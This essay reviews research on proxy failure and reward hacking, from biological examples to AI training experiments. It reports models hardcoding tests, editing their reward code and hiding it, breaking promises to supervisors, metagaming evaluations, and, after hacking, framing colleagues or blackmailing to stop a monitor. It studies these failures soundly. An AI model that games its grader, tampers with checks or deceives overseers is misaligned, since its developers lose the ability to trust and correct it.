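Organisms constantly use one thing as a proxy for another, though natural selection itself does not. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, collect examples from biology, economics and neuroscience under the name *proxy failure*. They argue that whenever a system selects or rewards things according to an imperfect proxy for its goal, pressure builds to push the proxy away from the goal. This happens even if no one intends it, provided that the feedback has real consequences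 and the proxy can be raised without serving the goal.

In early pregnancy, for example, a mother's body once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to make a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival whether or not they were healthy. As both sides kept adapting, embryos came to produce huge amounts of this hormone, and mothers' bodies came to require that much.

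Some marsupials bear more young than they can feed, so the newborns have to race to a teat. An observer in 1920 counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is a reasonable proxy for health, but the newborns have evolved unusually strong forearms, and one that has put most of its growth into them can beat a healthier rival that has grown evenly.

Choosing a mate raises similar problems. Females of many fish and bird species prefer males with red, orange or yellow colouring, which biologists often regard as a reliable sign of fitness. But some male fish make alternative pigments that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. Biologists disagree about how common such deception is. Many expect signals that persist to be mostly reliable, because females that choose mates using misleading signals should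 leave fewer offspring. John and colleagues don't try to settle that dispute, and their examples show only that these failures occur.

Proxies inside the brain can fail in the same way. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value, used to decide which actions deserve time and attention. Many addictive drugs raise this signal directly, strengthening the patterns of neural activity that lead to drug use. Those patterns compete with one another, but they can't plan to exploit the signal. Sweetness is also a proxy, since it normally indicates energy. The artificial sweetener aspartame tastes about 200 times sweeter than sugar without supplying that energy. Unlike the neural patterns, people exploit this proxy on purpose, because they want the taste without the calories.

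Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, suggest that such proxies don't ruin most people because people have many goals, each a different proxy for fitness, and the brain keeps them in balance. On this account, addiction occurs when the brain gets stuck on one goal. If this is right, it qualifies Turner's encouraging comparison between people and AI systems, because people have many partly independent drives that can limit the damage, whereas a policy gradient method combines its graders' scores into a single number. An exploit that raises this number enough can outweigh everything else.

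The graders in these examples all evolved, and natural selection also limits how badly they can fail, because a male with ornaments so cumbersome that he dies before he can mate leaves no offspring, however attractive he is.

Reproduction itself is harder to game. The best candidates for gaming it are selfish genes called *segregation distorters*. When a parent has two different versions of a gene, each version normally has a 50% chance of reaching each child. A distorter improves its own odds, for example by disabling the sperm that carry the other version. Suppose a distorter reaches 95% of its carrier's offspring but makes the carrier 30% less fertile. A parent who would otherwise have had 100 offspring and passed the gene to 50 of them now has 70 and passes it to about 66. The distorter will therefore spread while it is rare, even though it makes its carriers worse off.

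The distorter's extra copies exist, so it hasn't falsified a record of how many it has made. It is still natural to call it a hack, because it is disastrous for the organism. John and colleagues say that selfish genes of this kind have bypassed the organism's own reproduction, which is its proxy, and directly achieved the goal of transmitting genetic information. A gene's spread therefore can't be gamed in the way an organism's interests can.

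But selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress the distorter. Sexual reproduction also reshuffles genes every generation, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues note that this favours genes that work well alongside any other genes over those that depend on particular ones.

### Why people don't maximise their genetic fitness

People don't seem to aim at spreading their genes. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* treats it as uncontroversial that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. For example, few men try to donate as much sperm as they can, although many could easily have more descendants that way.

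Turner cites this as evidence that selecting for something doesn't create a desire for it, and Yudkowsky cites it as evidence that training on an exact objective doesn't instil that objective. Whether either inference applies to AI depends on why people turned out this way.

One explanation is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. A genetic change can't make people want something they can't represent, so selection could only favour desires for things they did recognise, such as food, sex, status and children. Some of these desires were close to a desire for fitness itself. Cannell points to the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines and the ancient command to be fruitful and multiply, which suggest that selection, or culture, could attach desires to the nearest concepts available.

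This explanation does not apply to a pretrained model, which already has the concept of reward. That removes one reason to expect models not to seek reward, but it isn't evidence that they will seek it, since their training data also includes a great deal about helping people.

A second explanation is that natural selection doesn't act on values directly. Pope (2023) makes this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a reply to people who expect AI abilities to jump suddenly without alignment keeping up. In his account, evolution shapes the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards, and a person's values then form over a lifetime of learning. If the brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Evolution also can't correct a person's values during their lifetime if they are learning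 to want the wrong things.

Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are like two separate training runs, in which the same initial system learned from different experiences and ended up behaving differently. On this view, contraception isn't an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. This is a good point about people who grow up with contraception, but it is less convincing for women who were already adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale. Many of them took it up quickly, apparently because it served desires they already had. Pope could answer that adults never stop learning, but these women's basic desires probably didn't have to change for them to start taking the pill.

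This second explanation also mostly fails for a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour thousands of times, whereas evolution can only change the starting point for a new learner. Developers therefore have much more direct influence over an AI's motives than evolution had over ours. But gradient descent has no separate set of values to adjust, and it strengthens whatever raises the reward. With a gameable signal, greater influence could make things worse by fitting the model's motives more closely to the grader's mistakes. The explanation would be more relevant to AI systems that keep learning long after training ends, because their goals could change without further reward from their developers.

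The writer Kaj Sotala makes a more basic objection in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, which is that evolution never selected people for fitness in the first place. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the trait is what selection is for. Sotala illustrates this with someone who breeds moths because they like pale ones. There are 100 moths, and their colour depends on one gene with a light version and a dark version:

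| Colour | Moths | Allowed to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Light (two light copies) | 36 | 36 |
| Intermediate (one of each) | 48 | 36 |
| Dark (two dark copies) | 16 | 8 |

If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, so their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness, which light moths happened to have.

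In the wild, birds select among moths much as a breeder would, and the traits they select for can change. Dark peppered moths became common in English cities when pollution blackened their surroundings, and light ones took over again when the air improved. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, but once every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than before.

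Sotala argues that evolution selected people for a mixture of desires, including desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and that people still have these desires. Limiting family size isn't new either. In one study of Ayoreo foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that human evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that trained goals persist as abilities grow.

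The commenter leogao objected that the traits evolution selects for aren't arbitrary. A breeder can choose light or dark moths on a whim, but birds eat whichever moths are easier to see, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any particular colour is. The commenter agreed that people have kept their old drives, but argued that those drives now lead to surviving offspring much less reliably than they used to. Sotala accepted that a goal can have very different consequences in a new setting, but rejected the claim that human evolution gives strong reason to expect an AI to depart almost unrecognisably from what its developers trained it to do.

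Old drives can produce very new behaviour. People have always feared disease, but that fear only recently helped lead them to eradicate smallpox. An AI could keep the motives it had in training and still surprise its developers once it had more options.

Sotala's distinction between a measure and a target applies only partly to AI training, because there the reward changes the policy. A pretrained model can also reason about its reward in advance, and may be able to alter it. Even so, the distinction fits Turner's view that training can reinforce habits without making a model care about reward.

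Sotala also expects AI training to be more reliable than evolution because developers can keep selecting for the same thing. But a gameable grader's mistakes stay the same too. Training on the calendar bug would select for passing tests, and an agent that faithfully kept doing that would hardcode the answers whenever that worked.

Cannell disputes that anything went wrong in human evolution, counting it as a success because people are so numerous. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, there should be traces of some that did, such as the ruins of cities built by early relatives of elephants. Cannell grants that people could only be here to discuss the question if their own lineage had survived, so human survival is weak evidence by itself. The missing ruins don't add much, though, because if human-level intelligence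 has evolved only once on Earth, there would be no ruins even if it usually made species stop reproducing.

One commenter replied that people plainly fail to maximise their genes' share of the next generation, often knowingly. Both sides can be right, because a species can multiply enormously while its members aim at other things. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good, though it acknowledges that this conclusion is more controversial.

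Cannell's argument applies to a pretrained model only if its developers can measure success as directly as one can count descendants. Cannell judges success by what people want from AI, not by the reward a grader computes, so an AI that served people well would be a success whatever its motives. But developers of a coding agent usually see the reward first, and in the worked example the reward kept rising while the share of working patches fell.

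## Evidence from controlled training experiments

AI researchers can train copies of the same model on the same tasks and change only the reward, or only the instructions that come with it. In some of these experiments, models learned a wrong goal even though the reward had no loophole. In others, the result depended on whether the reward had a loophole. In a few, it depended less on the score than on the model's reasoning or the text it had been given when it earned the score.

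### Wrong goals from a correct reward

The CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right when researchers moved the coin to the left, had learned from a reward it couldn't game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When they kept the reward the same but placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agent became much better at finding it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, also without changing the reward, and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

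Langosco and colleagues built other games on the same principle. In one, the agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another, it earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

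These results support Turner's argument that a reward can't favour one of two things that always occur together. In the yellow gem experiment, it isn't clear what the right goal would have been, because nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered. It is also unclear how far these agents had goals at all. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

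The researchers compare their agents to people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. But unlike these agents, a language model could read a sentence explaining that the goal of the game is to get the coin.

### What a loophole adds

A gameable reward can cause problems that a perfect one wouldn't. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid mazes, designed to test the safety of simpler agents, into text for language models. Some mazes have both an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should go round a track and gets points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single arrow tile for the whole episode. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile,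 and the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward. After training on Boat Race, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about zero. On Absent Supervisor, the largest had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In a maze where the two rewards were identical and the layout changed between training and testing, the models mostly learned the intended behavior. So training on the faulty reward created the gap, even though the prompts never mentioned a reward. This makes it hard to attribute the exploit to a desire for reward.

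The result seems to be partly due to the models not knowing what the designers wanted, since the prompts didn't mention the task either. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training. But a version of the same model that reasons before acting scored 48 without being told the task.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. The models find the exploit almost at once, training reinforces it, and they never try the intended route. Giving more precise credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore and giving them a longer memory of past moves did not fix this. Turner argued that limited exploration protects an agent from rewards it never finds, but in these experiments it kept the agents from discovering honest behaviour.

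Better exploration might not have led the smaller models to complete laps in Boat Race, though. The reasoning model that completed laps had an observed reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 that the smaller models got from stepping back and forth. Even if a model had tried both, training would have favored the laps only slightly.

A loophole does not always lead to hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers first trained a Qwen2.5 model to imitate example solutions, some of which hacked the grader, and then applied reinforcement learning with a gameable reward. The model hacked heavily. When they removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward rose to about 0.78. The replicator equation would predict this for a strategy that starts out extremely rare, whereas the exploit in Boat Race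 was close to the first thing any model would try.

### From gaming to tampering

In a real network, unlike in the worked example, strategies share weights, so training that rewards other kinds of cheating could make tampering more likely. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested this.

"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (Denison et al., 2024) describes training a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. Early tasks rewarded echoing a user's political views, and later ones rewarded acts such as altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The model was then given access to a version of its own training code, including the part that set its reward. It was never rewarded for editing that code, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit the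 code in 100,000 trials.

Turner cites this result because tampering was so rare. The model tampered in only about one in 730 trials, even though the researchers had trained it to cheat, told it about its training and given it a private scratchpad to plan in. People who worry about reward-seeking point out that the rate rose from zero without any training on tampering. The helpful model never tampered, but at the same rate it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference isn't due to chance.

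The experiment doesn't show why the model tampered. A model that has learned to edit a checklist might edit a reward file out of a similar habit, without caring about reward. The comparison with the helpful model is also loose, because that model had never done the same tasks under honest graders. Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. When the researchers retrained the model not to flatter users, it tampered much less often, though still more than the helpful model did.

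### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

A later Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), reported much broader effects. This account of it relies on two later papers. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models trained on coding environments with loopholes learned to exploit the loopholes and then misbehaved elsewhere too, pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in unrelated situations.

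Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 103 coding problems with wrong test cases. The model could pass by hardcoding the expected outputs or by making the program exit before the tests ran, and its instructions included hints about both. Other copies trained in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed.

They then tested the models in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if regulators catch one more human manager breaking the rules, which gives it a reason to frame a colleague. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitor that detects misaligned AI. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Copies trained with the loopholes closed also behaved better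 than the models that hacked.

This experiment is close to the test needed to show that the contrast matters, because repairing the grader changed how the models treated people who had no connection with the original task. However, it used one model and one set of problems, and the model was told about the hacks, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

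However, the models didn't go wrong in the way Cotra describes, since framing a trader doesn't raise a model's score on a coding problem. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn from pretraining text to associate reward hacking with being untrustworthy in general, and that reinforcing the hack therefore makes them untrustworthy in other ways too. This is closer to Turner's suggestion that updates extend whatever concepts a network is already using, although here the concept seems to be something like "the kind of AI that cheats".

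Training on reward hacking does not always lead to broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the main test after training on examples of reward hacking. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters had become more active, which they interpret as a possible early warning of misalignment.

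### Permission to hack

If models misbehave more widely because they associate hacking with untrustworthiness, then breaking that association should help even while the loophole stays open. Inoculation prompting tries to do this. MacDiarmid and colleagues told models that hacking was acceptable, and the models kept hacking but misbehaved much less elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the reported reduction at 75 to 90% and say that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude, its family of language models.

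Jose and Stastny found the same with Llama. Models that learned to hack under an instruction calling it "aligned behavior" scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never hacked. The loopholes and the hacks were the same, and only the instruction had changed, so a gameable reward doesn't by itself determine how a model will behave elsewhere. This kind of instruction may not work on every model, since Jose and Stastny note that a replication by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit.

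Earlier experiments tested inoculation in *supervised fine-tuning*, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on solutions that all hardcoded a test case. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on the given test, the model later hacked less without the instruction than if it had been trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any code in C#, worked much worse.

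In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less.

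The arithmetic for a table of strategies fits this explanation. If strategy i has score y_i and probability p_i, then

∂ log p_i / ∂y_i = 1 − p_i

Imitation training therefore reinforces a behaviour more strongly the less likely the model already was to produce it. Suppose a model hardcodes 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to. Training on one example of hardcoding raises the score for hardcoding with a strength of 0.99 if the prompt lacks the instruction, but only 0.1 if the prompt includes it.

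This can't be the whole explanation, because the technique worked on the Qwen model even though none of the instructions Wichers and colleagues tried on it made it hack before training. Small changes in wording also had surprisingly large effects. In an experiment on flattery, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than one to "respond as if" it was.

The model may instead learn to misbehave only when something like the training instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a training set that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on it called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90 answers. When the researchers added an inoculating instruction during training about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying,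 most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler in tests without the instruction. When the researchers put it back, these models did so nearly 100% of the time. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters led some of them to call themselves Hitler.

These models learned by imitating answers that they hadn't written. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, usually with its reasoning included, and both differences seem to reduce misalignment. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues think this partly explains the good results at Anthropic. They also point out that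 those results came from tests without the training instruction, and that their own models looked safe in such tests too.

A customer's innocent request to a coding agent could revive suppressed behaviour if it resembles the inoculating instruction. Developers can't easily list such requests in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts best revive suppressed behaviour when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training, and that similar wording is a weaker predictor.

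Changing a model's attitude to hacking before reinforcement learning may not make it safer. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view in debate, but its statements were a poor guide to what it would learn from hacking. After it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36.

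### Honest answers and suspect reasoning

Inoculation can limit the damage when training rewards hacks. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) shows in an experiment that hacking can also increase when training rewards only honest solutions.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the test cases was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model special-cased its solution 28% of the time. The researchers then sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked the results by hand. They trained the model to produce these solutions, but left out the instruction to pass the tests even by special-casing. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before.

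The likely cause is the model's reasoning before its answers. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning in half of the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered building a workaround for the wrong test, then decided to write the correct program first. The training had rewarded both the right answer and the thinking about how to cheat.

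Azarbal and colleagues report that training on these honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as training on nothing but hacks. The comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, the model trained on hacks was trained with the instruction to pass the tests at any cost still in place. That instruction in effect inoculated the model, since it could learn to hack only when told to.

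Training on the same honest solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. If a model's reasoning already includes cheating, examples of deciding against it may reduce hacking on balance.

Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that a model might still learn the wrong lesson from perfect labels, counts the result as a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. A commenter objected that this treats two claims as one. Training on written reasoning obviously makes that reasoning more likely, because it is part of the text the model learns to produce. The experiment doesn't test whether reward also strengthens the unwritten computations behind an answer. Nobody had tried training on the answers alone, which would help to separate the two effects.

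It is also unclear how often ordinary reinforcement learning would have this effect. GRPO gives the tokens in a model's reasoning the same advantage as those in its answer, so it can reinforce thoughts about passing the tests when they precede an honest solution. But suppose that 30% of the attempts with such thoughts end in a hack, and that the other attempts contain no hacks. If the grader gives hacks 0 and honest solutions 1, attempts with the thoughts earn 0.7 on average and the others earn 1 (assuming that every honest solution is correct). Training would then make the thoughts rarer. Azarbal and colleagues avoided this by discarding the hacks instead of penalising them, and by using an instruction to make the thoughts more common. They say that their procedure is almost certainly not why frontier models hack.

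Even a perfect grader could reinforce thoughts about tests if such thoughts helped the agent solve problems honestly. This is plausible, because reading the tests is a good way to find out what a program should do. An agent with that habit might then cheat under a weaker grader.

### Cheating that spreads without training

Information about a gameable check can change a model's behavior even when its weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

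Agents working alone, all copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read this sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

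The sentence changed what the agents believed about their grader without changing what the user wanted, and many of them changed their behaviour to match. That looks like reward-seeking, but the agents may also have read the sentence as permission. In another model, gpt-4.1, a note in the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44%. This fits the second reading, since the note made clear that passing the test proved nothing. Apollo Research and OpenAI have tested reward-hacking models for reward-seeking more directly.

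A teammate's example had a larger effect than the sentence. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The odds of copying a cheat were about 22 times higher when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected, noted that an audit had reversed its acceptance, or gave no verdict.

Rejection didn't stop the copying, though. In one experiment, an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to copy a rejected submission. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents how to pass the faulty test, since every correct solution failed it and a teammate's cheat contained code that passed.

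The cheating habit lasted only as long as the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat at the next problem, although its record was empty. Agents that had also started out with an empty record did so only 32% of the time. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32%. Training later models on such conversations might make the habit permanent, but Vaid didn't test that.

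Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently from the other models, although it faced the same gameable test and read the same record. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Differences in training may partly explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

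## Evidence from the training of frontier models

Vaid's agents cheated more often after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, but they may have taken this as permission to cheat. To learn whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, researchers have to change those beliefs without changing what the model thinks its users want. A team from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI found a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, copies of the model saved partway through training.

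### Why good behaviour does not reveal its motive

An agent that serves the user and an agent that serves the grader will both add the century rule to the calendar program if the grader rewards a correct calendar. They behave differently only when they believe the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

The obvious test is to describe a conflict between the user's request and the grader's criteria in the prompt. In one of the team's tests, the user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. In a transcript the researchers selected, a late o3 checkpoint noticed the mismatch and gave the answer the grader would reward. But newer models often recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. In another transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because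 graders would reward it for doing so. Siding with users is the right answer, but the model reached it by considering what graders would reward, which is the reasoning the test was meant to detect.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and the reasoning it does write often fails to explain its later actions.

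### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles, that present a false claim as true. They train one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so the model can't learn its response by imitation.

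An earlier version of the method, which taught each copy about only one authority, failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that sincerely wants to help users might copy the grader's style because it assumes graders reward what users like. Teaching each copy that the grader and the users want opposite things rules out this explanation.

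Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions. If R is that rate, the *log-odds gap* is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model's style follows the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a model that already writes comprehensions 95% of the time has little room to write more. A rise from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. To avoid infinite values when a copy always or never uses comprehensions, the researchers add one imaginary case of each kind to the count.

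### Checking the method on models with known targets

The team first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each version, they told the model to act for one of these authorities and kept the episodes in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like its own goal, and trained it on the result.

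On short Python tasks, the method identified all three targets. The grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than in the reverse case. On three other sets of tasks, the method again identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but it measured the user-pleasing model as slightly favoring the grader over users.

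Højmark and colleagues attribute this result more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to put company policy above users' requests. Separate checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its target less firmly than the other two, although it had moved towards users compared with the original model. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a small positive gap on its own is weak evidence, since a model trained to please users can produce one. Changes between versions of the same model are better evidence, because a bias in the documents should affect every version in roughly the same way.

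### How o3 changed during training

The researchers took four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader's influence rose over training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general. The team also concluded that the rise wasn't adequately explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by longer reasoning giving them more chance to recall the documents. The rise was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task about promises. The evidence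 was mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

Nobody is harmed when a model chooses comprehensions over loops, so the team also tested honesty. In the promise task, an agent can finish its work only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise, with the log-odds gaps that follow from them:

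| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore had little effect on its behavior, while learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large one. A natural reading is that the model already assumed its grader rewarded finished work, a sensible assumption after long training on coding problems. In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed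 the same pattern.

An agent acting on habit should behave mostly the same when its beliefs about the grader change. The early checkpoint came fairly close to this, but the late one didn't. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary large-scale training can turn a model into a reward-seeker, at least on coding tasks.

This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also didn't compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts, so they can't rule out that fine-tuning changed the models in unintended ways. Random variation between copies is a smaller concern. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within six points of one another, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. A finding of no reward-seeking would be harder to trust than these positive findings,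 because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before models reliably used what they had read.

### Models that had learned to hack

Redwood Research supplied two further models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It had trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, so they could use the models as an independent check.

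In the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The larger rise for gpt-oss fits Redwood's separate observation that its gpt-oss model developed reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. Most of the other tasks also showed increases; the main exception was the promise task for Kimi.

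The documents never mentioned editing tests. If a model had learned only to edit tests, changing its beliefs about the grader would probably not change how it builds lists. So training on one exploit seems to have strengthened something more general. This also happened in the experiments by MacDiarmid and Jose and their colleagues, although there the general effect was misbehaviour that earned no reward.

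It is less clear how much of the 53-point increase in gpt-oss-120b came from the loophole. The model that hacks was compared only with the same model before training. The grader's influence also grew during o3's training, which nobody had designed to teach hacking, so some of the increase in gpt-oss-120b may come from reinforcement learning itself. Training another copy on the same tasks with the test files protected would separate the effect of the loophole from that of reinforcement learning.

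### Thinking about the grader

Researchers at OpenAI had noticed something similar in o3's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) takes the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario it has been given, for example by guessing what hidden tests will check.

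During the same capabilities-focused training, metagaming increased on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because it also appeared on tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

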